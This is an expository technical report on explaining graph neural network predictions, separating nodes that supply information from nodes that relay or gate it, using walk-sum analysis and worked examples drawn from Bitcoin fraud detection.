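# Telling influential nodes from nodes that only pass messages on, in explanations of graph neural networks

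## How a graph network reaches a prediction and what explaining it means

A graph is a set of nodes and the edges that join them. Bank accounts joined by payments form a graph, and so do atoms joined by chemical bonds or papers joined by citations. A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model that takes a graph as input and predicts something about it, such as the class of one node or a property of the whole graph. The prediction comes without an explanation, so researchers have built methods that pick out the nodes and edges behind it. These methods often give the same mark to a node whose own data drove the prediction and to a node that only passed on data from other nodes.

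In *Detecting Fraud in Financial Networks*, Nguyen, Boersma and Acar (2025) trained a GNN on Elliptic++, a public Bitcoin dataset with 822,942 wallet addresses and 203,769 transactions. Wallets and transactions are both nodes, and each edge joins a wallet to a transaction. The model gave one wallet a fraud probability of 0.84. To explain this prediction, they removed nearby edges one at a time, out to four hops (a hop is one step along an edge), and measured how much the model's error rose. They kept the ten edges with the largest effect that together formed a connected subgraph. With the other edges in the neighbourhood removed, the model still gave a fraud probability of 0.891.

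Those ten edges include a fraudulent transaction, several fraudulent wallets and one non-fraudulent transaction. Nguyen and colleagues explain the non-fraudulent transaction by noting that it connects to a fraudulent wallet and "contained relevant information for the model decision". These are separate claims, because a transaction can connect a wallet to the rest of the graph without its own fee or volume affecting the prediction. When the researchers trimmed the explanation to six edges, it contained one fraudulent transaction and five non-fraudulent wallets, and the fraud probability rose to 0.96. It is far from clear why five non-fraudulent wallets would help explain a prediction of fraud.

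Suppose all the nodes are accounts, and a model flags account A as fraudulent. Account C belongs to a known fraudster, and account B is ordinary but has dealt with both. An explanation of the flag marks B and C. C is presumably marked because its record pushed the prediction towards fraud, though it might also be a link to something further out. B could be marked because its own record had the same effect, or only because C's record had no other way of reaching A. An investigator deciding whether to open a file on B needs to know which. *Explainable Fraud Detection with GNNExplainer and Shapley Values* (2025) makes a related complaint about fraud work in general, that a static graph on its own is a vague explanation that people can read in conflicting ways.

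### Message passing

The network starts from node features, a vector of numbers $x_v$ for each node $v$. In Elliptic++, a wallet has 56 features, including the total Bitcoin it has sent and received. Each layer performs one round of message passing, in which every node receives a message from each of its neighbours, an aggregation step combines those messages into a single vector, and an update function merges that vector with the node's previous state. After the last layer, a readout turns the node states into a prediction. Much of the vocabulary comes from *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry* (Gilmer, Schoenholz and colleagues, 2017), which showed that at least eight earlier models fit one scheme of message, update and readout functions.

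Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?*, write the layer in a form that covers most models in use:

$$h_v^{(l+1)} = \phi^{(l)}\Big(h_v^{(l)},\ \bigoplus_{(u,v)\in E} c_{uv}^{(l)}\;\psi^{(l)}\big(h_u^{(l)},h_v^{(l)}\big)\Big)$$

Here $h_v^{(l)}$ is the state of node $v$ after $l$ layers, with $h_v^{(0)}=x_v$, and $E$ is the set of edges. An undirected edge counts as two directed ones because messages run both ways. The function $\psi$ produces the message from sender $u$ to receiver $v$, and the coefficient $c_{uv}$ scales it. The aggregator $\bigoplus$ is a sum, a mean or another operation whose result does not depend on the order of the messages. The function $\phi$ computes the updated state. Training sets the weights in these functions, and the graph determines which pairs $(u,v)$ exchange messages.

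Three models recur throughout the literature on explanations, and they differ mainly in the coefficient:

- **GCN** takes a degree-normalised sum, $\sum_u h_u/\sqrt{\tilde d_u\tilde d_v}$, where $\tilde d$ is a node's number of edges plus one, and the sum includes $v$ itself (Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*).
- **GIN** takes a plain sum, $(1+\epsilon)h_v+\sum_u h_u$, and passes the result through a small neural network (Xu, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?*).
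- **GAT** takes a weighted sum, $\sum_u \alpha_{uv}Wh_u$, whose attention weights $\alpha_{uv}$ add up to one over $v$'s neighbourhood and depend on the states at both ends of each edge (Veličković, Cucurull and colleagues (2017), in *Graph Attention Networks*).

These rules are old by the standards of the field but still in use. Di Mauro and colleagues ran their 2026 experiments on GCN, GIN and GATv2, a later variant of GAT. More expressive designs exist, but none has replaced the plain sum in routine use, according to the overview *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026). Xu and colleagues describe GCN's aggregation as a mean, which can mislead readers, because the coefficient in Kipf and Welling's own rule depends on the sender's degree as well as the receiver's. A message from an account with many connections therefore shrinks more than a message from an account with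 few.

In a small worked example, the three accounts form a row, C–B–A, and each has a single feature, 1 for a fraud record and 0 for none. C starts at 1, and B and A start at 0. Every learned weight is 1, $\epsilon$ is 0, and we leave out everything after the sum.

In a GIN, B's state after one layer is 0 + 1 + 0 = 1, while A's is still 0. After the second layer, A's state is 0 + 1 = 1. In a GCN, the values of $\tilde d$ for C, B and A are 2, 3 and 2, so each of the two steps multiplies the signal by $1/\sqrt6$ and A ends at 1/6. In a GAT, A's final state depends on the attention weights. If C has weight 0.8 in B's sum and B has weight 0.5 in A's, A ends at 0.4. A different record for B would generally change both weights.

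A does not receive anything directly from C in any of these models. In the second layer, A receives B's state, which by then includes C's 1.

### The computation graph and its reach

It helps to draw the network unrolled, with a separate copy of each node for every layer. He, Rafiey and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients*, define the computation graph of a node $v$ in an $L$-layer network roughly this way. The top level holds only $v$, the level below holds every node within one hop of $v$, the next holds every node within two hops, and so on down to the bottom level, which carries the input features and holds every node within $L$ hops. Edges run only from each level to the one above, so the computation graph has no loops even when the input graph does.

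For account A in a two-layer GCN, the computation graph has six node copies: A, B and C at the bottom, A and B in the middle, and A at the top. Seven edges connect them, including those from a node to its own copy in the next layer. The edge from B to A appears twice, once per layer. The edge from C to B appears only once, because a message sent from C to B in the second layer would arrive too late to reach A. A layer edge is an edge of the input graph as used in one particular layer. Of the two layer edges from B to A, the first carries B's own record and the second carries that record mixed with whatever B has received.

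An $L$-layer network has a reach, or receptive field, of at most $L$ hops. After one layer, a node's state depends on its own features and those of its direct neighbours. Each further layer extends this dependence by one hop, because the node takes in its neighbours' states, which already depend on nodes farther away. Kipf and Welling describe GCN this way, and Veličković and colleagues give the network's depth as an upper bound on the reach of GAT. The actual reach can be smaller, because a zero weight or an inactive unit can stop a signal well short of $L$ hops.

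A few hops can reach many nodes. Most nodes in Elliptic++ have at most five edges, but if a wallet and all the nodes around it had exactly five each, and no two paths from the wallet met, 425 other nodes would lie within four hops. An explanation therefore has to select among them. Nguyen and colleagues chose both the four-hop radius and the limit of ten edges by judgement, considering how much a person can read.

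The bound also assumes that nodes exchange information only along edges, which is not always true. *Explainability Techniques for Graph Convolutional Networks* (Baldassarre and Azizpour, 2019) uses a more general model that keeps a vector for the whole graph. Each layer can compute that vector from all the nodes, and the next layer can feed it back to them, so two layers are enough to link any two nodes, however far apart.

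A node's input features can also contain information about other nodes. Of the 165 features that Elliptic++ supplies for each transaction, 72 summarise transactions one hop away. Nguyen and colleagues dropped those 72 because message passing would summarise the neighbours anyway. If they had kept these features, some of what looked like a transaction's own data would have described its neighbours, and no analysis of the network's layers could have separated the two.

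### What the explanation is an explanation of

An explanation needs a target, which is the output it explains. For the flagged account, the natural target is the score for the class "fraud" at node A. For a molecule, the target may be a prediction about the whole graph. The readout then uses every node's final state, so the relevant computation graph has all the nodes at its top level. For GIN's readout, Xu and colleagues concatenate summaries of the node states from every layer, including the input, so each node's raw features reach the output directly as well as through its neighbours.

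The target can also be a hidden state $h_v^{(l)}$, for someone who wants to know what a middle layer has picked up. Only the first $l$ layers and the nodes within $l$ hops of $v$ can affect this target. In the three-account example, A's state after one layer depends only on A and B, so an explanation of that state that marks C is wrong, even if C affects the final prediction. A's state after two layers does depend on C. A node's relevance therefore depends on the target, even within the same trained network. Because a hidden state is a vector, an explanation that uses single scores must also specify which number it explains, such as one coordinate.

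Explaining why a model predicted fraud also requires choosing which output to explain, because the answer can depend on that choice. A classifier produces a raw score, or logit, for each class and then converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one. The probability of fraud can therefore fall because the logit for "not fraud" rose, even if the fraud logit did not change. Di Mauro and colleagues mainly measured the logit of the originally predicted class, and held that class fixed while they altered the graph. They also measured its probability and the margin between it and the other classes. The result of their comparison of two ways of ranking edges could depend on which measure they used.

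### The usual forms of explanation

An attribution is a score for how much a part of the input or of the computation contributed to the target. In their work on edges, He and colleagues write it as a function that assigns a real number to each edge of either the input graph or the computation graph. Scoring the computation graph can give the two layer edges from B to A different scores, while scoring the input graph gives both the same score. Most attributions concern one prediction at a time, and the common forms are as follows.

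Node scores give each node one number. *Parallelizing Node-Level Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (2026), for example, explains a node's class with an importance value for that node and one for every neighbour.

An edge mask gives each edge a value, often between 0 and 1, that sets how much of the edge to keep. GNNExplainer, one of the earliest and most widely used methods, learns such a mask by optimisation.

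A subgraph either includes or excludes each node or edge. It can be obtained by applying a threshold to a mask, as *Efficient Higher-order Subgraph Attribution via Message Passing* (2026) describes, or by searching directly over candidate subgraphs, as SubgraphX does.

These marks leave much open even in a case with no intermediary. Baldassarre and Azizpour built a toy infection problem in which a sick person infects a neighbour through a physical contact but not through a virtual one, unless the neighbour is immune. The network had to predict everyone's state after one step. They applied three explanation methods to a single newly infected node. One method, based on how sensitive the output is to small changes in the input, gave high relevance to the infected node itself. Another gave relevance to the sick neighbour but very little to the edge. The third, layer-wise relevance propagation,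 which splits the output into contributions layer by layer, assigned relevance to both the sick neighbour and the physical contact. Baldassarre and Azizpour note that this third explanation is the closest to how a person would describe the infection.

They could check the answers because they had written the infection rule themselves, and because the infection spread only one step, so no node could act as a go-between. The edges in their example also had a feature, physical or virtual, that could receive a score. Where edges have no features, or all have the same ones, they warn that these methods propagate nothing back to the connection, even though its presence is informative. Bitcoin investigators can't check explanations in the same way, because they don't know the underlying rule and the process they study takes more than one step.

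Schnake, Eberle and colleagues (2020) point out in *Higher-Order Explanations of Graph Neural Networks via Relevant Walks* that a node's score does not settle whether the node is important by itself or because of its connections to others. This applies to account B. When an explanation of a trained network marks a node as important for a target, the node's own features may have contributed to the target (making it a source node), other nodes' information may have reached the target through it (making it a relay node), or both. The problem is to determine which of these happened, and what kind of evidence could show it.

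## Supplying information and passing it on

The output of a linear network, meaning one with no nonlinear functions between its layers, splits into pieces that each start at one node and reach the target by one route. Adding up the relevant pieces gives exactly how much B supplied and how much it passed on. Trained networks are rarely linear, though, and parts of this calculation no longer hold once a node can switch off other nodes' messages.

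### The output as a sum over walks

Suppose each node has a single number as its feature. Let $w_{uv}^{(l)}$ stand for everything that multiplies the message from $u$ to $v$ in layer $l$, which means the coefficient times the learned weight. A node also carries its own state from one layer to the next, and the simplest way to write this is as a self-loop, an edge from the node to itself. Each layer is then

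$$h_v^{(l)}=\sum_u w_{uv}^{(l)}\,h_u^{(l-1)}.$$

Substituting the sum for one layer into the sum for the next, all the way from the input to the target $t$, gives one long sum of products:

$$z_t=\sum_{(v_0,\dots,v_L=t)} x_{v_0}\prod_{l=1}^{L} w_{v_{l-1}v_l}^{(l)}.$$

Each term belongs to one walk, a sequence of nodes, one per layer, along which information moves to the target. The value of a walk is the feature of its first node times the weights of the layer edges it uses. Nodes may repeat, because information can stay at a node for a layer or leave and return. *Relevant Walk Search for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (2026) counts any sequence of nodes as a walk, so a graph of $M$ nodes has $M^{L+1}$ walks. Most have a value of zero because they jump between nodes that no edge joins.

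He and colleagues reach the same sum through the chain rule. They write the output as the sum of each node's features times the output's derivative with respect to those features, then expand that derivative into a sum of products, one for each path through the computation graph. If the features are vectors, the weights become matrices and the sum keeps its form. Each walk then combines many routes through individual units of the network. *Relevant Walk Search* notes that the strongest single route may visit different nodes from the strongest walk, since many weak routes can add up to a strong walk.

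Writing $c(W)$ for the value of a walk $W$, we can now define two quantities for a node $v$:

$$S(v)=\sum_{W:\,v_0=v}c(W),\qquad R(v)=\sum_{\substack{W:\,v_0\neq v\\ v\in\{v_1,\dots,v_{L-1}\}}}c(W).$$

The source contribution $S(v)$ of a node $v$ is the total of the walks that start at it. Its relay contribution $R(v)$ is the total of the walks that start elsewhere and pass through it. A walk's last position doesn't count as passing through, because every walk ends at the target and the target would otherwise relay all walks from other nodes. A source node has a nonzero $S$ and a relay node has a nonzero $R$, so a node can be both. A pure relay is a relay node with $S = 0$.

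### Three nodes in a row

This example uses the row A–B–C again, but with C as the target. The network has two layers, takes plain sums with self-loops, and has all weights equal to 1. The features are A = 5, B = 2 and C = 1. The numbers for this example and its variants were calculated for this report and do not come from a published experiment.

After one layer, B's state is 5 + 2 + 1 = 8 and C's is 2 + 1 = 3. After the second, C's state is 8 + 3 = 11. Five walks make up that 11:

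| Walk | Value | Starts at | Passes through |
|---|---|---|---|
| A → B → C | 5 | A | B |
| B → B → C | 2 | B | – |
| B → C → C | 2 | B | C |
| C → B → C | 1 | C | B |
| C → C → C | 1 | C | – |

The source contributions are 5 for A, 4 for B and 2 for C. B also relays 6, of which 5 comes from A and 1 comes from C's own feature, which passes to B and back to C.

These quantities predict what happens when someone interferes with B. Blanking B's feature, which means setting it to zero, wipes out the two walks that start at B and leaves an output of 7. Removing B altogether wipes out every walk that touches it and leaves only C → C → C, so the output is 1. B's removal therefore costs 10, made up of 4 that it supplied and 6 that it passed on. (In a plain-sum network it makes no difference whether we delete B's edges or set the messages on them to zero, as Di Mauro and colleagues prove. In other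 networks it can.)

Suppose instead that B's feature was already 0. The output is 7 and blanking B doesn't change it, so B is a pure relay. Removing B still lowers the output by 6. An investigator who used only the removal test would find B somewhat important and could easily conclude that B's own record was suspicious, even though B has no record.

The removal test can also miss a node completely. If B's feature is −3, its source contribution is −6 and its relay contribution is still 6. The two cancel, so the output is 1 whether or not B is in the graph.

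### Why relay contributions do not add up

Every walk starts at exactly one node, so the source contributions always add up to the output. Relay contributions need not add up to it. In the example, they are 6 for B and 2 for C, a total of 8, because two of the five walks have no intermediary. Adding source and relay contributions together gives 19, since A's 5 is counted for both A and B.

In deeper networks, relay contributions also overlap. If we add a fourth node D, with feature 3, on the far side of A, and a third layer, the output becomes 32. The walk D → A → B → C has a value of 3, and both A and B relay all of it. Removing either node would destroy the walk, so it is reasonable to credit each with the full 3. Over the whole graph, the relay contributions add up to 37, which is more than the output. A statement such as "B relayed 40% of the prediction" can be true, but the percentages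 for different nodes can add up to more than 100%, so a pie chart can't show them.

Edge scores have a similar problem. He and colleagues prove that, in a linear network, the contributions of all the layer edges within any one layer add up to the output. In the A–B–C example, the edges in each of the two layers contribute a total of 11. Adding the scores of both copies of every edge gives 22, because this counts the same information once in each layer.

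### What a hidden state or a node score leaves out

B's state after the first layer is 8, but only 2 of that came from B's feature, so the state can't be used as a measure of what B contributes. Xiao, He and colleagues (2026) make the same point in *Learning Interpretable Tumor Microenvironment Representations by Fitting Pan-Cancer Cell State–Niche Correlation* about networks that model cells influencing their neighbours. They add that a distant cell can influence the receiver through several neighbours at once.

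The distinction matters when interpreting methods that measure a node's influence by removing it. In *Fast Inference of Removal-Based Node Influence*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2024) estimate how much a trained network's predictions would change if a node disappeared. They split the change into the loss of the node's hidden state, the change in the weights nearby nodes use to combine their remaining messages, and the resulting effects on more distant nodes.

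For the single target C, Li and colleagues' method splits B's total of 10 into 8 for the lost state and 2 for the knock-on effect, because C's own state after one layer falls from 3 to 1. The weights in a plain sum don't change. Neither term isolates B's source contribution of 4. Half of it is included in the 8, along with the 6 that B relayed, and the other half is the knock-on effect. The split works well as a fast estimate of the total effect, which is what Li and colleagues wanted, but it doesn't separate supplying information from passing it on.

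Scores based on input features have the opposite gap. Schnake and colleagues say the ambiguity they noted in node scores arises because such a score attributes the output to the features that enter the first layer. It may therefore reflect a node's importance there and miss its importance in later layers. When they sum the scores of whole walks by first node, they recover the node scores of an earlier method. In the linear case, such a score is the source contribution alone. For A–B–C, the scores are 5, 4 and 2, and none of them measures B's relaying.

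Quite different networks can produce those three scores. Suppose a single layer gives C the feature of A with weight 1, that of B with weight 2 and its own with weight 2. The output is again 11, and the node scores are still 5, 4 and 2. But nothing passes through B, so removing it lowers the output by 4 instead of 10.

### A node that shuts others out

We can add a ReLU after the first layer of the two-layer network. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones alone. It changes nothing with the original features, because every state is already positive. But if B's feature is −7, the first layer's sums are −2 for A, −1 for B and −6 for C, so ReLU sets all three to zero and the output is 0.

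Blanking B sets its feature to zero and raises the output to 7. That 7 comes entirely from A's 5 and C's 2, which B's −7 had blocked. B is a gate node, meaning that its own state changes whether, or how strongly, other nodes' messages get through.

A common way to score nodes is to multiply each feature by the gradient of the output with respect to that feature. In a linear network, this gives the source contribution exactly. Here it gives every node 0, because a small change to any feature leaves all three sums negative and the output at 0. He and colleagues note that edges have the same problem, since inactive units make gradients vanish and it becomes impossible to tell what an edge would do on an active path.

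In the linear network, B would simply be a strong negative source, with a source contribution of −14 and an output of −7. With the ReLU in place, none of B's −14 reaches the output, and B's effect depends on the other nodes. If A and C both had features of 0, the output would be 0 with or without B's −7, so B would have no effect.

Xiao and colleagues use a simple example to show why no formula can settle this. If a network adds two messages $m_1$ and $m_2$ and then squares the sum, the result contains $2m_1m_2$, which depends on both senders and has no unique division between them. The ReLU has the same effect, though it is harder to see.

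The output of a ReLU network is still a sum over walks, because the network is linear for a given input once we know which units are active. Schnake and colleagues prove that the output decomposes completely over groups of edges, and so over walks, if the layers are piecewise linear and positively homogeneous, meaning that multiplying the input by a positive number multiplies the output by the same number. ReLU networks without bias terms meet both conditions. For B = −7 the decomposition consists of five walks worth 0 each, which correctly add up to 0 but don't explain why the output is 0 and not 7.

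The relay contribution can mean either what a node relays in the network as it actually ran or what it would relay with its feature blanked. For B, the first is 0 and the second is 6. The two are always equal in a linear network, so the definition didn't need to distinguish them. Removing B can't show which one to use, because removal both opens the gate and destroys the route. The output rises only from 0 to 1, which makes B look unimportant.

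The linear theory can still hold on average if each ReLU unit is active at random, independently of the others and with the same probability, an assumption that He and colleagues borrow from earlier work. The expected output then behaves like that of a linear network. I think this assumption is reasonable for comparing methods over many inputs, but it rules out gates. B is a gate because its own feature determines which units are active.

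### A node that changes the weight on another's message

Attention in a graph attention network (GAT) acts as a softer gate. The weights on the messages a node receives add up to one, so raising the weight on one message lowers the weights on the rest.

Suppose a node T receives messages from P, with feature 8, and Q, with feature 2, and ignore T's message to itself. At first both get a weight of 1/2, and T's state is 4 + 1 = 5. Suppose also that blanking Q's feature triples its attention score before normalisation, so that the weights become 1/4 for P and 3/4 for Q. T's state falls to 2. Of the drop of 3, only 1 is the loss of what Q supplied. The other 2 is P's message shrinking from 4 to 2. (These numbers are also calculated here.)

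Q is not a relay for P, because no walk from P to T passes through it. Since a gate can lie outside the route it controls, someone who looks for gates only along the routes from P to T will miss Q.

With the attention weights the network computed, the sum over walks is again exact, and so are the source and relay contributions. Shin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Faithful and Accurate Self-Attention Attribution for Message Passing Neural Networks*, use these weights to score edges. For each place where an edge occurs in the computation leading to the target, they multiply its attention weight there by the attention weights on the rest of the route, then add up the results.

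In a two-layer GAT trained on an artificial infection task, the edge from node 40 to the target, node 27, appears in both layers. In the second layer, it has a weight of 0.25 and leads directly to the target. In the first layer, it has a weight of 0.9, but the information must then pass through node 27's self-loop, which has a weight of 0.25. The edge's score is therefore 0.25 + 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.475. Averaging the two weights, as earlier work did, would give 0.575 and would not account for how much of the signal is lost after the first layer.

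The correction identifies the routes correctly, but the score contains no features. It measures how much of a message an edge would let through, so an edge that carried a message of zero would get the same score as one that carried a large message with the same weights. The score also treats the weights as given, so it does not measure Q's effect on P's message.

Xiao and colleagues designed a network whose output is an exact sum over neighbours. Their model predicts how far the activity of each gene in a cell departs from the average for its cell type, using the 49 nearest cells. It computes a separate representation for each sender-receiver pair, then takes an attention-weighted sum of one term per sender, with no nonlinear step afterwards. Because there is only one round of aggregation, no node relays messages at this stage.

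A plain sum can't easily express effects that need a combination of neighbours, such as a signal that works only when another type of cell is present, so Xiao and colleagues added a second, deeper part to the model for those effects. Even the additive part has gates because, as they acknowledge, the attention weights make each sender's share depend on the other cells in the neighbourhood. The shares add up exactly to the prediction, but you can't tell from them what the model would predict if one sender were blank.

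With attention, a node's source contribution no longer determines the effect of blanking that node. It still does in a GCN without a nonlinearity, because the GCN's coefficients depend only on how many edges each node has.

### A hub among identical nodes

When a graph has no node features, modellers give every node the same constant value. No node then has distinctive information to supply, but some nodes can still matter much more than others.

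Schnake and colleagues trained a two-layer GIN to distinguish two kinds of artificial graph in which every node had the feature 1. The first kind was grown by attaching new nodes mostly to nodes that already had many connections, and the second by favoring nodes with few. The network was right more than 95% of the time. Schnake and colleagues then used their GNN-LRP method to score each walk in a graph of the first kind, and found that walks passing through or staying in the high-degree node contributed most. Walks among the poorly connected nodes were irrelevant or counted slightly against the prediction.

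A small star graph illustrates the definitions. A hub has four neighbours with no other connections, and the target T is one of them. With two layers of plain sums, self-loops and every feature equal to 1, T's state is 7. The hub supplies 2 of this and relays 4. If the hub has nine neighbours, T's state is 12. The hub still supplies 2 but now relays 9, so its importance grows only because of its connections, as it should.

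The 2 is hard to interpret, because blanking one of the hub's other neighbours reduces T's state by 1, and so does removing that neighbour from the graph. The neighbour's feature records only that the node exists, so this example can't separate what the node supplied from the fact that it was there. The source contribution also depends on using 0 as the reference point. The node scores that Schnake and colleagues discuss multiply each gradient by the difference between a node's features and some reference state. If the reference is the all-ones state, every difference is zero and no node is a source.

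Retraining experiments in *On Discprecncies between Perturbation Evaluations of Graph Neural Network Attributions* (2024) are consistent with this. Removing edges leaves some nodes isolated, and the experiments compared keeping those nodes in the data with discarding them. In datasets without node features, discarding them made almost no difference. In datasets with features, keeping them let a retrained network reach fairly high accuracy even with hardly any edges left. This is evidence about what the data contain, not about what the original network used, since a retrained network may use information that the original ignored.

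The relay contribution is easier to defend, although it too consists of other nodes' 1s. In the star it works as a count, because T's state depends, through the hub, on how many neighbours the hub has. Removing the hub takes T's state from 7 to 1, whatever the reference value. But dividing that drop into the part the hub supplied and the part it passed on requires someone to choose a reference value for a feature of 1.

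## How more layers spread influence

Each added layer lets a target node draw on nodes one hop farther away, and also gives information from nearby nodes more routes to it. In a small or tightly connected graph, most of these new routes go through the same few well-connected nodes, so a deeper network can depend heavily on intermediaries even when distant sources have little influence.

### Influence as a derivative

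Researchers usually measure a node's influence by how much the target's final state would change if the node's input features changed slightly. Xu, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Representation Learning on Graphs with Jumping Knowledge Networks*, define the influence of node $v$ on target $t$ in an $L$-layer network as

$$I(t,v)=\sum_{i,j}\left|\frac{\partial h_{t,i}^{(L)}}{\partial x_{v,j}}\right|$$

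where $i$ runs over the numbers in the target's final state and $j$ over the numbers in $v$'s features. The table of these derivatives is the Jacobian. Dividing each node's score by the total for all nodes gives the target's influence distribution, a set of shares that add up to one.

Influence in this sense differs from source contribution. In the two-layer A–B–C network with C as the target, raising B's feature by 1 raises the output by 2, whether B's feature started at 2 or 0. B therefore has 2/5 of the influence even when it is a pure relay, with a source contribution of 0. The influence distribution also leaves out relaying, since A's data counts only toward A's share even though it passes through B.

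### Counting the walks

Every weight in the A–B–C network is 1, so the derivative with respect to a node's feature is the number of walks from that node to C. Adding a layer changes each node's count to its current count plus the current counts of its neighbours. With one layer, the counts for A, B and C are 0, 1 and 1.

| Layers | Walks from A | Walks from B | Walks from C | Total | Touch B | Start elsewhere and pass through B |
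|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 12 | 11 | 6 |
| 4 | 8 | 12 | 9 | 29 | 28 | 16 |

With two layers, C has twice as much influence on itself as A does on C. With four, A has 28% of the walks and C has 31%. With more layers, both shares approach about 29%, and B's approaches about 41%. C would then depend on its own record no more than on that of A, which is two hops away. These limiting shares do not depend on distance from C. They match a standard measure called eigenvector centrality, which gives a node a high score if its neighbours have high scores.

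At any depth, only one walk avoids B, the one that stays at C throughout. The share of walks that touch B is 4/5 with two layers, 11/12 with three and 28/29 with four. A method that marks nodes by the walks that touch them will mark B more strongly as the network gets deeper, even though B's share as a source hardly changes. If all the features are equal, B supplies as much as it relays in the two-layer network, but in the four-layer network it supplies the contribution of 12 walks and relays that of 16.

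A row of three nodes is an extreme case, because A can reach C only through the middle node. In a graph with many routes between two nodes, no single node has to lie on nearly all the walks.

### Influence as a random walk

Trained networks have learned weights and ReLUs, so some walks count for more than others. Xu and colleagues prove that, under one strong assumption, these differences cancel on average in a GCN that takes a plain mean over each node and its neighbours. The target's expected influence distribution is then the distribution of a random walk that runs backwards from the target towards the sources, taking one step per layer. At each step, the current node and each of its neighbours are equally likely to be the next node.

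The proof first splits the Jacobian into one term per walk, as in the walk sum. Each term contains the averaging coefficients along the walk, the weight matrices of the layers, and a 0 or 1 for every ReLU unit along the way. Xu and colleagues assume that all routes through the units are active with the same probability $\rho$. Each walk's expected term then contains the same $\rho$ and the same product of weight matrices, and both cancel when we divide by the total. Only the coefficients remain, one factor of $1/\tilde d$ for each node that receives the message, and these are the step probabilities of the random walk.

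For A–B–C with two layers, the random walk gives A 1/6 of the influence and B and C 5/12 each. With four layers, the shares are 25%, 43% and 32%. As layers are added, they approach 2/7, 3/7 and 2/7, in proportion to each node's $\tilde d$. Averaging therefore changes the numbers but not the pattern in the table.

The usual GCN coefficient gives nearly the same result. It multiplies a walk's weight by $1/\tilde d$ for each intermediate node and by $1/\sqrt{\tilde d}$ for each of the two end nodes. A relay with many connections lies on many walks, but its high degree reduces the weight of each one.

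Taken literally, the theorem implies that training can't change which nodes influence a target, because the learned weights cancel. This is implausible for a network that has learned to respond to some records and ignore others, but the ReLU assumption excludes such selective responses, as a similar assumption excluded gates in the linear theory.

The proof also has a smaller gap. Influence scores add up absolute values, and the average of an absolute value is generally larger than the absolute value of the average. Xu and colleagues calculate the expected Jacobian and then treat the result as if it gave the expected scores. *BANGS* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a paper on choosing unlabelled nodes for further training, avoids this problem by defining influence from the expected Jacobian.

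Xu and colleagues compared heat maps of influence in trained GCNs with heat maps of random walks from the same nodes, and found them similar. This is evidence that the theorem isn't an artefact of its assumption, although comparing selected nodes by eye can't show how often the theorem fails. They also extended the result to attention networks by using a random walk biased towards some neighbours, but they treated the attention weights as fixed, so the extension leaves out gates too.

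### What happens in deep networks

How fast influence spreads depends on where the target node is. In a tightly connected part of a graph, known as an expander, a random walk's distribution becomes almost uniform after a number of steps proportional to the logarithm of the number of nodes. Xu and colleagues show this in a Google Plus social network, where a walk from the dense core soon covers almost the whole graph. A walk from a tree-like outer part covers only a small fraction of the graph until, after five steps, it reaches the core and suddenly spreads.

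An explanation of a five-layer network could therefore include only a few nodes for one account and thousands for another. For the outer account, influence from most of the distant sources would also have to pass through the few nodes that connect its branch to the core.

The same process helps explain over-smoothing. *Deep Graph Learning will stall without Network Science* (Blöcker, Rosvall and colleagues, 2026) describes over-smoothing as the exponential convergence of node representations as message passing continues. Random walks from different targets end up with the same distribution, so explanations based on influence would list the same sources for every target. In the A–B–C row, the distributions are nearly the same after four layers. The shares of A, B and C are 8/29, 12/29 and 9/29 when C is the target, and 9/29, 12/29 and 8/29 when A is.

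Residual connections, which add a node's previous state to its new one, slow the spread of influence. Xu and colleagues found that GCNs with such connections resemble lazy random walks, which are more likely to stay at the current node at each step. The added probability of staying is about the same for every node, so it can't suit both the core of the graph and its outer branches.

### Why self-loops can reduce a node's influence on itself

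*The Self-Loop Paradox* (Lampert and Scholtes, 2023) shows that adding a self-loop to every node can make nodes keep less of their own information in a graph neural network with two layers, although one would expect them to keep more.

Without self-loops, only two walks of length two end at C: A → B → C and C → B → C. One of them starts at C, so C has half of the influence on itself. With self-loops, this share falls to 40%, because the number of walks from C to itself rises from one to two while the total rises from two to five. B's share of the influence on itself falls further, from 100% to 3/7, or about 43%.

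Lampert and Scholtes prove the general result for random graphs with a given set of node degrees, a degree being a node's number of edges. They write $\langle d\rangle$ for the average degree and $\langle d^2\rangle$ for the average squared degree. The expected share of two-step walks that return to their starting node is $\langle d\rangle/\langle d^2\rangle$ without self-loops. Adding them changes it to

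$$\frac{\langle d\rangle+1}{\langle d^2\rangle+\langle d\rangle+\langle d^2\rangle/\langle d\rangle+1}.$$

The second share is smaller whenever $\langle d\rangle^2+\langle d\rangle>0$, which is true of any graph with edges. The step from walks to influence relies on the assumption that the network passes messages along all walks of the same length with equal probability. The result doesn't apply directly to GIN, which handles a node's own state separately from its neighbours' states.

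The effect can be small. In one set of synthetic graphs, the share of returning walks was 10.3% without self-loops and 9.6% with them. Lampert and Scholtes found the paradox in 13 of 23 real datasets, although their formula predicted it in all 23. They suspect that the random-graph model leaves out correlations present in real graphs, such as those between the degrees of neighbouring nodes.

They also looked for an effect on accuracy in the 15 datasets where self-loops were useful. In 11 of these, adding a second layer improved a GCN's accuracy more without self-loops than with them. This fits the theory, but accuracy depends on many things other than a node's influence on itself.

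For explanations, it may matter more where a node's own information goes. Without self-loops, C's record can reach C's final state only if B relays it back. With three layers and still no self-loops, it can't get back, because every return trip in this row takes an even number of steps. Someone who found that C's features had no effect on C's prediction might conclude that the model had learned to give them no weight, when the cause was the odd number of layers.

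### Bottlenecks and over-squashing

A relay has only one fixed-size state in each layer. In the two-layer example, B's state would still have been 8 if A's feature had been 4 instead of 5 and B's had been 3 instead of 2, so C would have received the same information from that state in both cases.

Real states are vectors and can hold more, but deeper networks also put more into them. The wallet from the first section has 425 other nodes within four hops, in a graph where every node has five edges. Each of its five neighbours has to pass on data from 85 nodes, including itself. When too many sources share too few routes, the network becomes less sensitive to distant nodes, which is called over-squashing.

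The walk sum gives a limit on this sensitivity. Suppose that states are single numbers, that no learned weight is larger than $w$ in size, and that $\hat A$ is the matrix of the graph's coefficients, all of them fixed and none negative. Then

$$\left|\frac{\partial h_t^{(L)}}{\partial x_v}\right|\le w^L\,(\hat A^L)_{tv}.$$

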